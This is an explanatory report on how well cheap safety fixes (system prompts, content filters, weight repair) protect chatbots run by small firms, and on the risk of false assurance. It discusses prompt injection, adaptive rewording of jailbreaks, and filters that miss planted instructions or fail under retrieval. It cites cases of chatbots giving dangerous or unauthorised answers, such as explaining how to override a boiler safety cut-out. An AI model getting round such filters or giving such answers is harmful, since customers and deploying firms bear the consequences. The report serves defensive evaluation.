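# Cheap post-hoc safety fixes and the risk of false assurance for small deployers

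## What a cheap safety fix is and what false assurance means

An organisation that puts an AI chatbot on its website usually rents a general-purpose language model that someone else trained, then adds whatever safety measures it needs. A *cheap post-hoc fix* is a safety measure added after training that takes hours rather than months and needs no full retraining. A *small deployer* is an organisation with few or no AI or security specialists that offers or uses a system built on someone else's model. Small deployers rely on cheap fixes because they can afford little else. The danger is *false assurance*, which means believing that a fix protects more than it does and acting on that belief.

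Pellow Heating is an invented firm of twelve people that sells and services domestic boilers. A chatbot on its website answers questions about fault codes, warranties and appointments. The chatbot uses a large AI company's model, which Pellow accesses through a software platform for a monthly fee. A freelance developer spent two days connecting it to the boiler manuals, the warranty terms and the appointment book. During a trial, the chatbot explained to a customer how to override a safety cut-out. The freelancer then added a paragraph of instructions and switched on the platform's filter, which stops 96% of harmful requests, according to its product page. The owner now has to decide whether to launch the chatbot.

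### Who controls what

The EU's AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system "under its authority". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses "deployer" for any organisation that runs a system on other people, which includes Pellow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the makers of general-purpose models as a tier above both. They generally have more technical expertise than providers and deployers but know less about how people will use the product. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, would almost never move Pellow up to that tier, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

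The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, includes a worked case close to Pellow's situation. A customer chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model will read. The model maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting the model's known weaknesses, and the platform for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for filters, input checks and limits on data access. The deploying organisation is responsible for which data the chatbot could reach and for the response to incidents.

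Pellow may have two of those roles without having noticed. Under CoSAI's scheme, when a firm buys a finished chatbot, the vendor is responsible for the standing instructions and the safety systems. A firm that builds on a managed platform, as Pellow's freelancer did, is responsible for both itself.

Obligations are passed down this chain more easily than knowledge of risks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, binds customers who reach its Claude models through resellers, and their end users too. But the firm at the end of the chain may not know of a risk that others built in. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), who call this firm the "user" (the Act's deployer), give three reasons in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*: a supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably for commercial reasons; it may be unaware that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only from the combination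 of several suppliers' parts, so that nobody can observe it until the system is in use.

The public record does little to fill the gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information about outside testing. Some of those companies may well run tests they don't disclose, but a buyer cannot tell. The index describes the agent deployed on one business platform as a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither can fully see the other's part. The customer cannot inspect the model, and the platform cannot foresee every way the customer will use it.

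This complicates some standard advice. The G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that such firms often lack the in-house expertise to put guidance into practice, and suggests services with an established reputation for trustworthy AI, which spare them the effort of evaluating each system. That is sensible for a firm of twelve, but it leaves Pellow relying entirely on the supplier's assurances. Pellow can observe only the last layer for itself: its own instructions, a filter setting, and the system's answers.

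### Two families of fix

One family of fixes leaves the model unchanged and adds something around it. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation ("answer warranty questions only from the attached terms"). Writing one takes an afternoon and the ability to write clearly. A *filter* is a separate classifier that blocks or flags a model's inputs or outputs; vendors often sell it as a guardrail. Many platforms offer it as an optional setting; on others, a developer has to connect it. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski explain the appeal of filters in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*: the model needs no retraining, the team can update the filter separately, and one set of filters covers many uses. As a result, they write, teams often treat filters as the main safety mechanism when they should be a backup.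 All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with an interest in this claim, but the mechanism they describe is plausible.

The other family changes the model's parameters, called its *weights*. Suppose Pellow fine-tunes a model on three years of customer emails so that it sounds like the office. Even harmless training material can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a *weight repair* is a small further change meant to restore those refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, made such a repair with a single training example and one to two minutes of processor time. Their Llama-2-7B-Chat model complied with none of the harmful test requests at first, with 15.4% after fine-tuning on harmless database queries, and with none again after the repair. A Mistral model went from 23.6% to 34.5% after the same fine-tuning, and still complied with 17.0% after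 the repair. The repair takes very little computing, but it does take some skill, at least for Pellow, because somebody must be able to run a training job and then tell whether it worked.

### The figures that come with a fix

Those percentages are *attack success rates*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as the fraction of attacks judged successful in producing undesirable behaviour. The judge is a person or, more often for long lists, a *judge model*, an AI model that scores whether an answer is harmful. The opposite error, refusing or blocking harmless requests, is called *over-refusal* and is measured separately.

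A test is *static* if it uses the same list of prompts whatever the defence, and *adaptive* if the tester changes approach in response to the defence. Suppose Pellow's freelancer runs both kinds, first with the filter off and then on. The static test uses 100 requests that the chatbot should refuse. In the adaptive test, a colleague starts with the same 100 requests and may reword each one up to ten times after seeing the chatbot's replies. The numbers are invented.

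| Test | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Static: 100 harmful requests | 20 succeed | 4 succeed |
| Adaptive: the same 100 aims | 50 succeed | 35 succeed |
| 100 ordinary customer questions | 1 refused | 6 refused |

The 96% on the product page matches the 96 static requests in the table that failed with the filter on. But the model refused 80 of those even with the filter off, so the filter itself reduced the number of successful requests from 20 to 4. Against a persistent tester, it reduced successes from 50 to 35, which is still useful but much less impressive.

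Even a small increase in over-refusal can affect many customers. If Pellow has 1,000 conversations a week and ten of them contain a harmful request of the kind on the list, the filter prevents between one and two harmful answers and turns away about fifty more people with ordinary questions. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what a harmful answer could lead to.

Real gaps between static and adaptive test results can be wider than in the table. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), several defences with low attack success rates in static tests had rates of up to 50% in adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attributes the problem to researchers' common practice of reusing prompts that worked on earlier models, which makes building a robust defence look easier than it is. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini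 Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) still values static tests as a baseline measure of vulnerability, but warns that they leave out what a resourceful attacker would do next.

### Where the harm comes from

How much the adaptive row matters to Pellow depends on who is talking to the chatbot. Some harm comes from *mistakes in ordinary use*, as when a customer asks in good faith whether the warranty covers a pump and gets a confident wrong answer. Such errors can cost money. CoSAI describes an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the bereavement policy. *Casual misuse* comes from people who push a little to see what happens, with no plan and not much patience. CoSAI gives the example of a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. In a *determined attack*, the attacker wants something specific,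 such as the names and addresses in Pellow's appointment book, and keeps trying.

A fix can work for one of these and fail for another. The wrong warranty answer contains nothing for a content filter to catch. Burt and colleagues make the same point about plausible but inaccurate medical or financial guidance, which a filter can't distinguish from normal output. They add that *red-teaming*, trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses, also misses most of these errors because it concentrates on malicious input. An instruction to answer only from the warranty terms might help Pellow a good deal here, but it would do little to protect the appointment book.

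The same filter can perform very differently depending on what it is tested against. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless items. It flagged only 54% of instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, with nearly the same rate of wrongful blocks. A buyer protecting Pellow's appointment book needs the 54% figure, but a product page could truthfully quote the 85%.

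### Three conditions for false assurance

A weak fix is not yet false assurance. Three things have to hold together, and a deployer can check each of them.

First, the fix protects less in the deployer's setting than its reported figure indicates. The setting includes the model, the documents attached to it, the customers, and the sort of harm that matters there. Pellow's chatbot retrieves pages from manuals before it answers, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested filters under similar conditions. Adding retrieved documents to the question changed the input filters' verdicts in around 14% of cases. Harmless documents tended to push the verdict towards "safe", which helps customers with innocent questions but also makes harmful requests harder to catch. Protection also depends on the model. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a set of attacks on AI operators in control rooms, found that the same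 stack of filters can lower the attack success rate for one family of models and raise it for another. Pellow can check this condition with a small test of its own chatbot on *held-out cases*, meaning cases that nobody used to design or tune the fix.

Second, the deployer believes the figure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI practice with earlier industrial disasters, says that organisations with poor risk perception treat benchmark results as safety and see risk as a property of the model instead of its use. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) reports that small firms are also overconfident about ordinary security tools. To check for this belief, a tester can ask the person in charge, before any test, to write down how many of 100 harmful requests will get through. An owner who writes "4" has accepted the product page's number.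 There is no danger of false assurance if the answer is "no idea, maybe a third", however well or badly the filter works.

Third, the deployer acts on the belief, by launching or by dropping another safeguard, and would have acted differently had it known the true figure. If Pellow would have launched even knowing that figure, it was willing to take the risk, and this condition isn't met. When protection from loss encourages risk-taking, economists call it moral hazard and safety engineers call it risk compensation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies both ideas to AI developers who let their agents guess more freely because mistakes are easy to undo. One way to check this condition is to list what the firm started or stopped doing in the month the fix arrived.

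This example uses invented numbers to show how the conditions combine. Without the filter, ten harmful requests a week at a 20% success rate produce two harmful answers. An employee reads the transcripts every evening and phones the customer in time in half the cases, which leaves one harmful answer a week that isn't caught in time. The owner switches on the filter, expects only 0.4 harmful answers a week, and stops the evening reviews. If the true success rate with manuals attached is 15%, the firm gets 1.5 uncaught harmful answers a week, more than before the fix. If it had kept the reviews as well, the figure would be 0.75.

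### The case for an imperfect fix

The best argument for using an imperfect filter is that letting 15% through is better than letting 20% through with no filter, and a firm that waits for a perfect one will launch with nothing or not at all. Some filters do far better than Pellow's. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports one in production use that wrongly blocks under 1% of requests and wrongly allows under 2%, though its operators stress that it needs continuous upkeep and don't claim that it gives complete protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress with layered safeguards, in which several imperfect measures are used together, though attackers still succeed at a high rate. A boiler firm will probably have many confused customers and a few bored ones for every determined attacker, so a fix that fails only against determined attackers may cover most of its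 risk.

All of this is right, and it is a reason not to forbid a cheap fix until a full evaluation is complete. But it depends on the rest of the firm's behaviour staying the same. Makers of filters tend to state that condition themselves. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, presents its filter as one component alongside human oversight, logging and a way to appeal. Small deployers may or may not keep those other components once the filter is on. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the safety gain from seatbelts and better brakes drivers offset by driving less carefully, which is a reason to check what each firm did rather than assume an answer.

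## What small organisations check, and what they believe

Surveys of small organisations mostly record which controls they have, and much less often what they believe those controls achieve. This matters because an owner with several checks may be badly mistaken about a risk that an owner with none understands. There is good evidence on checks, at least for the UK, but little on beliefs, and most of that comes from small studies of other tasks.

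### What firms do about AI risks

The strongest source on checks is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Ipsos, a research company, questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It chose them at random and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses and registered charities, excluding sole traders. It also held 44 longer interviews with participating organisations.

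The survey included questions about AI for the first time. Among businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering them. Of the businesses in these three groups, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within twelve months and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers. Of those using or considering AI, 27% had such practices and 28% had no plans to introduce them.

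The 24% is a share of a group that includes firms only considering AI, which have nothing to secure yet, so it understates what actual users do. But firms with practices make up only about 7.4% of all businesses (24% of 31%), and even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would be about 35% of adopters. The question is also broad, so a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot would presumably count as a practice, as would a carefully tested filter.

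Medium and large businesses are more likely than average to have adopted AI (39% and 45%). The report does not break the 24% down by size, but micro businesses, those with one to nine employees, are such a large part of the business population that the overall figure is probably close to theirs. Other measures in the survey rise steeply with size:

| Measure | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
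|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Formally reviewed immediate suppliers' risks | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Has an external cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

Pellow has twelve employees, so it falls in the second column. A firm of that size is more likely to pay an outside provider for security than to write a security policy, and it rarely has a specialist who could question what the provider says. In both micro and small businesses, a senior or office manager is usually the person most responsible for cyber security, and very few have someone in an IT role who does this.

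Few businesses test software of any kind. In the past year, 18% audited their systems for vulnerabilities and 13% commissioned or ran a penetration test, in which someone tries to break in with permission. A small firm that never tests its chatbot is probably treating it like the rest of its software, and may have no particular view about AI.

### Trust in suppliers

When buying software, 22% of businesses consider security to a large extent and 20% to some extent. The largest group, 38%, do not treat it as a major concern because they buy from established companies, and 12% do not consider it at all.

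Buying from an established company is often sensible. A large supplier can patch and monitor its software better than a boiler firm can, and a small firm that tried to audit every supplier would have little time for other work. But the supplier's reputation is evidence only about its own software, not about the instructions and filter setting that Pellow's freelancer added.

In the longer interviews, a few organisations assumed that their data was encrypted without seeming certain of it, particularly where a supplier held the data. At one small professional firm, the respondent doubted that senior people thought about cyber security at all, saying "they just want to tell clients we are secure." A small firm in utilities or production described its only AI, a website chatbot, as "very restricted" and "like talking to our website". That may be accurate if the chatbot can only look up pages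 and repeat them, but it may also describe what the firm asked for rather than what it got. The only way to tell is to try requests that test the chatbot's limits.

Another interview shows why a missing control is poor evidence that a firm wrongly believes it is protected. A medium-sized firm adopted customer-management software that does not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), even though the interviewee had pointed this out during the purchase. Because the firm knew about the weakness, this report's definition makes it an accepted risk, perhaps an unwise one, rather than false assurance.

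Many respondents also did not know what protection they had. Although Ipsos spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security, 22% of businesses could not say whether they had any cyber insurance, and 18% did not know whether they held one of the main security certifications. People who answer "don't know" to these questions might well say the same about a filter.

### Two surveys with weaker samples

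Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in twelve countries for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten passed the questionnaire to businesses that use them, so the sample leans towards firms that already sell or work online. Japan accounted for 1,376 of the responses, and Finland and the United States for only 23 each. Because the headline results give every country equal weight, one Finnish firm counts as much as about sixty Japanese ones. The researchers warn against reading the results as representative.

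With that caution, 61% of the firms used AI, and three-quarters of those relied on simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. Nearly half of all the firms (46%) had minimal or no security measures. Yet the firms also reported high concern about cyber risks, and many saw those risks as an obstacle to using digital tools more. Owners who worry about these risks but do little to protect against them are short of time, money or skill, rather than simply overconfident.

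Pax8, a company that sells AI and cloud software to small firms through IT service providers, surveyed 1,150 business leaders at firms with 5 to 499 employees. The survey was online and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden. Its main results appear in IT Business Net's *Pax8 Research Finds Small Businesses Are Building AI Faster Than They Can* (2026), a reprint of the company's press release. Among firms that already use AI, 67% had built at least one AI tool now in regular use, with "built" covering everything from automated workflows to agents. Constantin (2026), in *Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI*, adds that a third of the firms that had built tools customise or fine-tune models, which makes weight repair a practical matter for more small firms than one might expect.

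The 36% figure for formal, documented review covers an even narrower group, US firms that build their own AI. The equivalent is 23% in the UK and 45% in Sweden. Another 41% of the US builders said they review consistently but without documentation, so 77% say they review regularly. In a five-person firm, an undocumented review could be a careful weekly check by the owner or a quick look when somebody remembers, and the survey does not distinguish between the two.

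Pax8 also found that 35% of firms using AI had discovered "shadow AI" (tools running without official approval) in the previous six months. Sweden had the highest rates of both formal review and such discoveries (55%), while the UK had the lowest rate of formal review and a discovery rate of 24%. Four countries are too few to prove anything, but plausibly firms that look harder find more. If so, a low count of known problems could result from too little checking as well as from having few problems.

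Pax8's press release concludes that small businesses need trusted partners to help them manage AI. Pax8's customers sell that help, so its account of a governance gap calls for some care, though its numbers are not far out of line with others. Pax8's previous survey found that 61% of small businesses used AI and 23% had a documented policy. OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* reports that a third or fewer of the small firms using generative AI train staff, set internal guidelines or look into the legal issues. The sampling is a bigger worry than the sales interest. The UK survey's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* lists online-only data collection and partly representative samples among the weaknesses of other surveys in this field. Pax8's survey collects data only online, and the OECD's has both weaknesses.

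### Why missing checks do not prove overconfidence

Together, these surveys make it very likely that most small deployers do little to check their AI systems. They do not establish that small deployers overestimate how safe their systems are. A firm may skip a check because it trusts the supplier too much, but also because it has judged the possible harm to be small, because nobody has time, or because nobody has considered that the chatbot could go wrong.

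Some of the evidence suggests that small organisations are cautious about AI. In Pax8's survey, 55% of small-business decision-makers personally spend three or more hours a week reviewing, editing or fact-checking AI-generated work. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* involved 3,500 telephone interviews with UK businesses between February and May 2025. Technopolis Group summarises the views on trust and safety in that research as "mixed and cautious", with concerns about data safety and accuracy and a wish for human oversight where errors could do harm. But people who worry about AI in general may still be very confident in their own chatbot. The interviewers also asked to speak to whoever oversees technology, and that person may not know what colleagues are using.

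In Pax8's survey, 66% of respondents said their business would not stay competitive over the next three years without AI, and in the United States the fear of falling behind outweighed the fear of a costly AI mistake. A firm under such competitive pressure might launch regardless of the failure rate, but a mistaken belief about the filter could still affect which other safeguards it kept.

### Studies that measure belief

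In laboratory studies, researchers have come closer to measuring belief. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) asked ten people without AI expertise to improve a cooking chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants tried things as they thought of them rather than testing systematically, and tended to generalise from a single success or failure. The sample was very small, and current models follow instructions much better than the one in that study. But the habit of stopping after one good answer comes from the person, and a better model might even encourage it, since the first answer will more often be good.

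In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks and let some use an AI assistant. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code overall, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities.

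In that result, protection fell as confidence rose, which is the pattern false assurance requires. But it doesn't settle the matter even for programming. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison with 58 students, in which the assisted group introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the unassisted group. Both experiments used assistants that are now several generations old. They also differ from Pellow's case in an important way, because a coding assistant is a productivity tool, while a filter is sold as protection. A filter would therefore probably raise confidence more, and with better reason.

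### The study that would test it

None of the surveys above can show whether small deployers overestimate how well their fixes work, because none pairs each deployer's own estimate with a measured failure rate. A study that did this would not be especially expensive, and most of its difficulties would be practical.

The researcher would first draw a random sample of small firms with a public chatbot, say 100 that use a cheap fix. The person in charge of each chatbot would see a few example requests, so that "harmful" meant the same thing to everyone, and then estimate how many of 100 such requests would get through. Independent testers would put 100 held-out requests to the chatbot and count how many did. If Pellow's owner wrote 4 and the testers counted 15, Pellow's gap would be 11 points. A firm that wrote 30 when 15 got through would have underestimated its protection, and might be turning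 away customers unnecessarily.

The average gap is the main result. If individual gaps varied with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average across 100 firms would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and the study would usually detect an average overestimate of about 7 points. The researcher should not look only at the worst chatbots, because the firms running them will look overconfident even if every firm is guessing at random. A guess can be too low by at most the true rate, which is 60 points for a firm at 60% but only 2 points for a firm at 2%.

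Comparing firms' estimates with the measured rates could show that firms overestimate their chatbots' safety, but not that this belief changes what they do. To test that, the researcher could tell a randomly chosen half of the firms their measured rate immediately and the others two months later, while reporting any result dangerous enough to need immediate action at once. If the informed firms reinstated human reviews or restricted their chatbots more often than the firms still waiting, the mistaken belief had been affecting their behaviour. If both groups carried on as before, the firms either accepted the risk or could do nothing about it.

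The study's main weakness would be that some firms would refuse to take part. Firms that let strangers test their chatbot are probably more careful than those that refuse, so the study would tend to understate the problem. Offering the test for free would help, as would recruiting through a platform that can see which of its customers have switched on a filter.

### Whether protection makes people less careful

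Even a well-informed owner may relax once a filter is on. Research on risk compensation is relevant to how much, as is research on *automation bias*, in which people check less carefully because a machine is also checking.

Experiments on risk compensation disagree, but two found evidence of it. *Improved safety through technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes. Over three years those cars had no fewer accidents than the others, and observers recorded riskier driving in them. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), 80 people wore an eye-tracking device mounted on either a cycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer gambling game, where a helmet could not protect them.

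However, *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results and two supported it. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely, although that may only mean that careful people buy helmets.

Hedlund's argument in *Risky business* (2000) may explain the disagreement. He argues that people are likely to compensate only if they notice the protection, it affects them, they have something to gain by behaving differently, and they are free to do so. A taxi driver with better brakes can finish a fare sooner, while a commuter in a helmet gains little by riding into traffic. Pellow's owner is more like the taxi driver, having switched the filter on personally and worrying less as a result. Dropping the evening transcript reviews saves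 the owner an hour, and nobody else insists on them. This is an argument by analogy, but it suggests that compensation will be most common where the remaining safeguard is tedious and voluntary.

The research on automation is closer to the case of a person reading transcripts that a filter has already screened. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. The comparison covers only events the aid missed, so it does not show that the aid was useless overall. Those events matter most to a deployer, however, because the human reviewer is there to catch what the filter lets through.

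Better AI can lead people to check its output less carefully. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with the lower-quality AI. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation. The size of the effect may be different in a small firm, because the experiment concerned hiring and the recruiters had less at stake than an owner would. But people in a small firm would probably also check less as the AI improved, since checking seems least worthwhile when the AI is nearly always right.

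Pellow's invented numbers illustrate roughly how far the employee's checking can slacken before the firm is worse off with the filter than without it. Before the filter, one harmful answer a week went uncaught. With the filter on, 1.5 a week get past it, so the firm is worse off if the employee's catch rate falls from a half to below a third. The students' performance in the flight simulation fell proportionally more, from 97% to 59%, though monitoring dials is a different job from reading transcripts.

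The same sum also shows why less care isn't always a mistake. If the filter were as good as the owner expected, Pellow could stop the reviews and still do better than before. Whether stopping them is sensible or reckless depends almost entirely on whether the figure is right.

Some evidence suggests that people keep checking an automated system if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 participants to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though some people still followed bad advice. The study is small, but the remedy takes little effort. An owner about to cancel the evening reviews could first read ten conversations in which the filter let something through. If nobody at the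 firm can produce ten, or even one, that may be because nobody has looked.

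## Choosing instructions and filters placed around a model

Suppose a customer writes to Pellow's chatbot, "My boiler shows a fault code and I can smell gas. How do I reset it?" An input filter may check the message, the model writes a reply influenced by the system prompt, and an output filter may check that reply before the customer sees it. Each component has different information available, which explains much of what it can and can't do.

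### One message, step by step

Pellow's freelancer wrote the system prompt weeks earlier, without knowing what anyone would ask. The model reads it along with the rest of its input. Training teaches models to give such instructions priority, but that priority isn't absolute, and nothing enforces the instructions. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) lists some typical one-line safety instructions, including "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." With an instruction like this, the model has to work out what safety means for a boiler. An instruction to give the gas emergency number first whenever a customer mentions a smell of gas is easier to follow and check.

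The customer's message goes to the input filter, usually a smaller model, which may also receive the earlier conversation. There is no answer to examine yet, so the filter has to classify the request by its wording, and it can't check whether the main model would have refused anyway. If the filter passes the message on, the main model receives it along with the system prompt, the retrieved manual pages and the conversation. This is more information than any other component gets, but the main model still can't verify who the customer is or whether the manual pages are current.

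An output filter receives the finished reply, often with the question, so it can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent question, which an input filter cannot do. However, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 13 filter set-ups and found that the same detector consistently added more delay when placed after the model than before it. A filter that performs well in one position also may not perform well in the other. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, when testers added retrieved documents, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter.

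When a filter blocks something, the software sends a fixed fallback reply, typically a short apology. Words such as "gas" and "carbon monoxide" may well set off a filter, and sending only an apology to a customer who smells gas could be dangerous. Pellow's fallback should give the gas emergency number and the office phone number, whatever the question was.

The freelancer must also decide what happens when the filter's answer is unreadable. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters. When the format of the filters' instructions varied, 13–21% of one NVIDIA filter's answers could not be read as a verdict. If the software treats those answers as "safe", the corresponding messages go unfiltered.

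Many filters produce a score, and a *threshold* turns the score into a decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a filter called Shieldstral that scores a social media post for each of ten kinds of harm and passes it only if every score is below 0.5, the default threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more messages, both harmful and harmless, and raising it blocks fewer.

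Some products, such as *OpenGuardrails* (2025), let the deployer set the threshold and categories for every request. Others offer a few named levels, and the names can mislead. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that "Low" commonly means the strictest setting because it refers to low risk tolerance. An owner who chooses "High" expecting strong protection may get the weakest filtering available.

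### The arithmetic of rare harm

Pellow handles about 2,000 conversations of five messages each in two weeks, or 10,000 messages. Suppose 20 are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 18 harmful messages and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the messages it blocks are harmful.

A filter could realistically block 2% of harmless prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a rate of 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service, but only 0.1% for the newer Llama Guard 4.

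The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, is

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it blocks. When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* swamps the result. With 2 harmful messages in 10,000, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right, and with 200, about 48% would be. Pellow doesn't know which of these is closest to the truth. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that deployers rarely know *p* precisely, and advises working out the answer for a plausible range.

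Small differences in a filter's performance also matter more when harm is rare. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes two runs of one filter on 945 chatbot replies, 6.5% of them harmful. The second run raised fifteen more false alarms and missed one more harmful reply, which cut the share of alarms that were correct from 69% to 57%.

The filter stops nine-tenths of the harmful messages, so it is not bad just because only 8% of its alarms are right. But if it blocks messages automatically, it refuses about 200 harmless ones, and some of the senders complain. If it sends its alarms to the office, someone has to read eleven harmless messages for every harmful one. Either way, the false alarms will soon make Pellow want to loosen the threshold, so that a message needs a higher score before the filter blocks it. The second column below shows a plausible result, again with invented numbers.

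| In 10,000 messages | Original threshold | Loosened threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages stopped | 18 | 12 |
| Harmful messages let through | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless messages blocked | about 200 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 19% |

Everything the staff can observe has improved. Complaints have fallen by three-quarters, and the alarms are correct more than twice as often. But four times as many harmful messages get through, and nobody notices because a missed message raises no alarm. Pellow could easily conclude that it had tuned the filter well.

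The firm would often do better to keep the strict threshold and apply it to fewer messages. *Evaluating Deception* points out that checking only high-stakes moments raises the share of checked cases that are harmful, and therefore the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 messages concern gas safety or the appointment book, including 15 of the 20 harmful ones. Filtering only those 1,000 would stop 13 or 14 harmful messages and block about 20 harmless ones. Both figures are better than with the loosened threshold, but the other five harmful messages go unchecked, and the approach works only if the firm has guessed correctly where most of the harmful messages will be.

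### How filters perform as bought

Unit 42 tested the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms, with every setting at its strictest and the same language model behind each. The test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 harmful ones that had previously worked against at least one model. It ended before 10 March 2025, so the products have probably changed. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing protection. The last column applies the measured rates for input filters to Pellow's 10,000 messages.

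| Platform | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | At Pellow: harmful stopped / harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 11 / 10 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 18 / 60 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 19 / about 1,300 |

Platform 3 caught two more harmful prompts than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance, but it blocked more than twenty times as many harmless ones. A buyer who compared only the number of harmful prompts caught would rate the two as equals. However, of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. Few of Pellow's customers ask for either, so the firm's rate of wrongly blocked prompts might be much lower, or higher if mentions of gas and flames trigger the filter.

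The platforms' output filters blocked two, one and none of the harmful prompts. These counts are low partly because the model had often already refused, which left nothing to block. Wang and colleagues separate the filter's effect from the model's by counting both how many attacks pass the filter and how many end in a harmful answer. On 1,000 prompts that people had shared online, Llama Guard as an input filter let 56% through, but only 6.2% produced a harmful answer from the small Llama model behind it. Without the filter the figure was 7.8%, so most of the protection came from the model.

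Other filters worked much better on the same prompts. WildGuard, placed before the model, cut the success rate from 7.8% to 0.4%, and two others cut it to zero. This is good evidence that a filter can reduce casual misuse. The filters' makers may have trained on these prompts, which were public, but a bored customer is also likely to copy a prompt from the web. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic says that many people give up if getting through takes enough work. The choice of product still matters a great deal, since SmoothLLM, which randomly alters the characters in a prompt, raised the success rate to 11.5%.

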